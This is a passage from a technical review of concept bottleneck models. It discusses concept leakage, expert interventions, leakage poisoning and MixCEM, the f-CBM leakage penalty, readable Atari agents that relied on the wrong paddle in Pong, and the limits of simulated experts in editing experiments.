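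However, leaked information may be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In four runs, the embedding model was about 90% accurate on robots with familiar feet but only 71% to 83% accurate on robots with new ones. The new robots' concept vectors did contain information about foot shape, since a classifier trained on them could tell pointed feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The model's label predictor was also trained only on familiar robots, so it could make little use of the foot-shape information in the new robots' vectors.

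The argument about interpretability is weaker. In the bird example, the leaky model's accuracy is at least 25.7 percentage points higher than that of the model that uses only the 22 concepts. So on at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model identifies the correct species and the concept-only model doesn't. Someone who read the concepts in those cases would probably not see why the leaky model chose that species.

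Many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, so overlap in the largest weights doesn't establish how much of the decision depends on the labelled concepts. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1, 500 unlabelled extra units each have a weight of 0.1, and all the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The concepts' combined contribution has a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.2, and so does that of the extra units, at 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.2. The extra units therefore account for half of the output's variance, though none of them has one of the five largest weights.

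Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining what makes a bird a particular species with explaining why the model chose that species. A concept-only model can't fully explain the first, and it makes more mistakes as a result, but its concept values do account for its own decisions, including the wrong ones. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs an explanation of the model's decision. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

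The two sides agree more on design than on principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate component for useful information that the concepts lack, so that the named components can carry only their own concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model already has such a component in its 500 extra units. Keeping the concepts and the extra units separate would let an auditor replace the extra units with their average values and count how many decisions change. If a quarter of the decisions changed, the concepts alone could account for at most the other three quarters.

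## Intervention and user studies: what happens when people edit or rely on the concepts

Averaging out the extra units tests how much of a decision depends on unlabelled information. To test whether the labelled part works as the labels suggest, a person can edit a concept by replacing a wrong prediction with the true value. The label predictor then recomputes the answer, which should improve.

If concepts leak, a correct edit can lower accuracy. The black-wings model from the previous section tells two species apart by whether the score for "black wings" is above 0.75. All of these birds have black wings, so an expert would set the score to 1. That puts every bird above 0.75, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

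A good intervention result is less conclusive than a bad one because it shows that the label predictor responds sensibly to true concept values, but not that it used the original concept predictions the same way.

Editing also doesn't test cause and effect in the world. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's value for swelling can still improve its diagnosis, because swelling helps to predict arthritis.

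### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Their X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and their bird models used 112 concepts. The researchers simulated an expert by using the true concept values from the datasets.

Correcting two X-ray concepts reduced the root mean squared error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independently trained models had the lowest error, although they had been slightly worse than the others before any edits. Their label predictors had learned from true concept values, so the corrected values were like the inputs they had seen in training. Correct edits slightly increased the error of a joint model whose training gave little weight to the concepts.

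Accuracy before editing was a poor guide to how well edits would work. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one left accuracy about the same but made edits less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

Edits also improved the bird models substantially, but the simulated expert's corrections partly revealed the correct species. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow that way. Each correction therefore supplied what was typical of the species. They edited only concepts describing visible parts of the bird, but they acknowledge that the results are optimistic.

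### Birds on new backgrounds

The same paper contains an early test of whether the bottleneck helps on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of place, such as a forest path. For the test, the researchers shuffled the places among the species. The last two columns show the share of birds that each model misidentified:

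| Model | X-ray error | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Concept labels, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on the original photographs but more accurate on photographs with changed backgrounds. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so in training it appears against many backgrounds, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species.

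This is good evidence that concept models can help under this kind of shift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the bottleneck models also learned from concept labels that the standard network never received. The network in the last row had the same labels but no bottleneck. It was the most accurate on the original photographs, but the comparison on changed backgrounds doesn't include it.

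The protection was also only partial. The bottleneck models still misidentified about half the birds and got about eight concepts wrong per bird, up from about four on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift, and that they wouldn't expect it from an arbitrary set of concepts.

### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, examined whether edits still help when the input itself is unfamiliar. They found a serious problem in models that let extra information through to make up for missing concepts. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by the vector

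p a(x) + (1 − p) b(x)

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and a(x) and b(x) are its vectors for "present" and "absent". The model computes both vectors from the image x. An expert who confirms the concept sets p to 1, but this leaves a(x), which still depends on the image. If the image is noisy, a(x) may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training.

In a standard model, each concept is a single number that an edit replaces with a constant, so correcting every concept removes everything that came from the noisy image. After all the edits, the standard models were equally accurate on clean and noisy images, while the embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem in the embedding models leakage poisoning.

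The result also matters for faithfulness because an embedding model can give different answers for two images with identical, fully corrected concepts, and someone reading the concepts couldn't tell why.

Their solution, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for every image and a residual r(x) that depends on the image. For a concept that is present, the vector is

ā + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

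where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction in bits. If p is 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the residual. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This works because concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. Training also rewards correct answers from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone, the same idea that Espinosa Zarlenga later used to defend benign leakage.

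On noisy images, MixCEM's accuracy after editing usually matched or beat the best accuracy that the corrected concepts alone would allow. The other leaky models fell short of it. The main exception was CIFAR-10, where the automatic concept labels probably contained many mistakes. On an animal dataset with only a tenth of its concepts, MixCEM improved on the embedding model by as much as 48%.

Edits matter so much here because, without them, the models classify corrupted photographs poorly. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both MixCEM and the embedding model correctly identified about 74% of clean photographs. Corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced this to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the embedding model. MixCEM also depends on an expert who can still recognise the concepts, so it may not help when noise hides them from people too.

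### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to remove leakage instead of managing it. Their model, f-CBM, predicts concepts from text and images together, such as a news article's abstract and photograph. For each concept, training adds the penalty

[ (I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)) / H(y) ]²

where c is the concept's reference value, ĉ its predicted value and y the label. In the black-wings example, the leak and H(y) are both 1 bit, so the penalty is 1. Squaring the difference also penalises a concept that carries too little information.

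The second change in f-CBM is to replace the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which passes each concept score through its own learned curve for each class and adds up the results. A linear predictor must treat a rise in a concept score from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and joint training can distort the scores to compensate. The network's curves can level off, and a person can still plot and read them.

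On the news articles, the curves halved the concept error and reduced leakage by 30%, while the penalty reduced leakage by 73%. Neither changed accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

Moreau and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with reference values, one after another, in four types of model. Only f-CBM improved consistently. The independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. A label-free model, which learns from automatic concept labels, hardly changed. CT-CBM, which uses a side channel during training and then removes it, got worse. These results support the view that leakage makes edits less useful.

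However, the experiment covers one dataset with four news categories. f-CBM was 97.7% accurate before any edits, so editing could add at most 2.3 percentage points. The reference values also came from other AI models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the 195 concepts, and two other models scored how closely each one matched the text and image. The test therefore shows that f-CBM works well with those scores, but it doesn't show that a journalist's corrections would improve it.

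### The cost in accuracy

The same study compares these models with an unconstrained network. These are the accuracies with the larger of its two base models:

| Task | No bottleneck | Independent | Label-free | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 91.5% | 86.2% | 91.7% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| DBpedia (text) | 99.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| N24News (text and images) | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
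| CUB, 15 bird species (text and images) | 95.8% | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.3% |

f-CBM loses less than one percentage point on the three easier tasks but 10.5 points on birds, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that f-CBM systematically matches unconstrained models. The bird result is even more striking because the researchers generated the text descriptions from the birds' listed attributes.

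An incomplete concept list is one cause of such losses. In 2025 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a standard concept model with all 112 concepts identified 71.0% of 200 bird species, compared with 71.2% for an unconstrained network. With a quarter of the concepts, the concept model's accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 71.4% for the unconstrained network. MixCEM and the embedding model reached about 74% even with the shorter list, so models that allow leakage need not lose accuracy.

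But f-CBM had all 112 bird concepts and only 15 species to distinguish, so a short concept list can't fully explain the gap. An automatic matching model produced f-CBM's concept scores, and errors in those scores may account for part of the gap.

### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

Inspecting concepts can also reveal unexpected problems. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari-playing agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. On nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as, or better than, ordinary deep networks with the same amount of training.

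In Pong, the tree moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the opponent follows the ball closely, with a correlation above 0.99 between their vertical positions. Making the opponent invisible reduced the SCoBots' scores to the level of random play.

The ordinary deep networks are built quite differently from the readable agent, but they failed in the same way when tested directly. This supported the hypothesis drawn from the readable agent. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

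Delfosse and colleagues solved the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. The resulting agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. This solution required a person to recognise that the agent was relying on the wrong object. Functional pruning might not have led to it, because pruning removes branches according to their effect on the score, and an agent that follows the opponent scores well in normal Pong.

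The edit worked cleanly partly because SCoBots get objects from a program that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory, instead of learning to detect them. The ball's coordinates therefore can't also carry hidden information about the opponent. Coordinates from a learned image encoder might. In a test with a simulated detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents that chose actions with a neural network instead of a tree did noticeably worse on only one game, Kangaroo.

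### Simpler games and human players

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the Pong test to other games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They made changes that should leave a game easier or about as hard, such as stopping the traffic in Freeway, where the player has to cross a road.

An online study tested whether the changes simplified the games, using 15 games and one variation of each. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the variation for 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on Ms. Pac-Man.

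The deep networks lost much of their performance on most of the variations. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Colour changes did not affect them, as expected of agents that receive a list of objects, but they failed many variations that changed how the game worked. IMPALA, a deep network with no concepts, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games but still averaged above the human expert level on the wider set of variations. Concepts therefore seem to help with some shifts, but an agent with a small drop is not necessarily the best player on the new task.

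### Forcing concepts on and off

Some newer agents learn their own concepts, so researchers have no true values to use when correcting those concepts. They can still force a concept to a chosen value and see what the agent does.

*Prism* (2026) edited the concepts used by agents that play the board game Go. It assigned five alternative concepts to each of 500 positions, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 tests. This shows that the concepts affect the moves, but not what the concepts mean. In a second experiment, the agent made random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. For a concept active in 15.4% of positions, this reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, the win rate fell by only 9.4 percentage points, so how often a concept appears is a poor guide to its importance.

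*Escaping Local Views* (2026) forced concepts off or on throughout a game played by several cooperating agents, which normally won every time:

| Concept | Win rate, forced off | Win rate, forced on |
|---|---|---|
| C9 | 0% | 30% |
| C11 | 0% | 60% |
| C14 | 10% | 70% |

Both changes did harm, so the agents seem to need each concept to vary with the situation. But a concept that never changes may also put the agents in a state they never saw in training. Each figure comes from only 10 games.

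*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes keeping a concept if removing it would make an agent confuse situations that require different actions. The paper reports that the selected concepts matched or beat hand-picked ones and made edits more effective, including in healthcare tasks. But the rule could discard a concept that distinguishes two reasons for the same action, the kind of information lost when the lending model's two refusal states merged.

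### Simulated experts and real ones

None of these editing experiments measured how well independent users understand or correct a concept model. The corrections to the image and text classifiers came from datasets or other models, and in the Pong experiment the researchers acted as the experts. The participants recruited by Blüml and colleagues played games without seeing any concepts. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a concept model might outperform either alone, but they say careful human studies are needed to show this.

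A simulated expert never makes mistakes, which matters a great deal when the model already recognises concepts well. The bird models got about 3.4% of concepts wrong on the original photographs, or roughly 4 of 112. A person who checked all 112 with a 5% error rate would replace those four errors with five or six of their own. Edits help only if people are more accurate than the model on the concepts they change, or can tell which predictions are likely to be wrong.

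The time it takes to correct concepts is another constraint. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a method for choosing which concepts to correct that needed 12 edits on average to halve the error, compared with 43 when concepts were chosen at random. If each edit took 10 seconds, that would be 2 minutes per case instead of about 7. These figures don't measure how many concepts a person can keep in mind while judging an answer.

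A controlled study could show one group only the model's answers and another group both the answers and the concepts, then compare how often each group accepts a wrong answer. Better decisions in the second group would show that the concepts are useful, but not that they are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights showed. To test faithfulness, researchers could ask participants to predict how a particular edit will change the model's answer, then make the edit and check.
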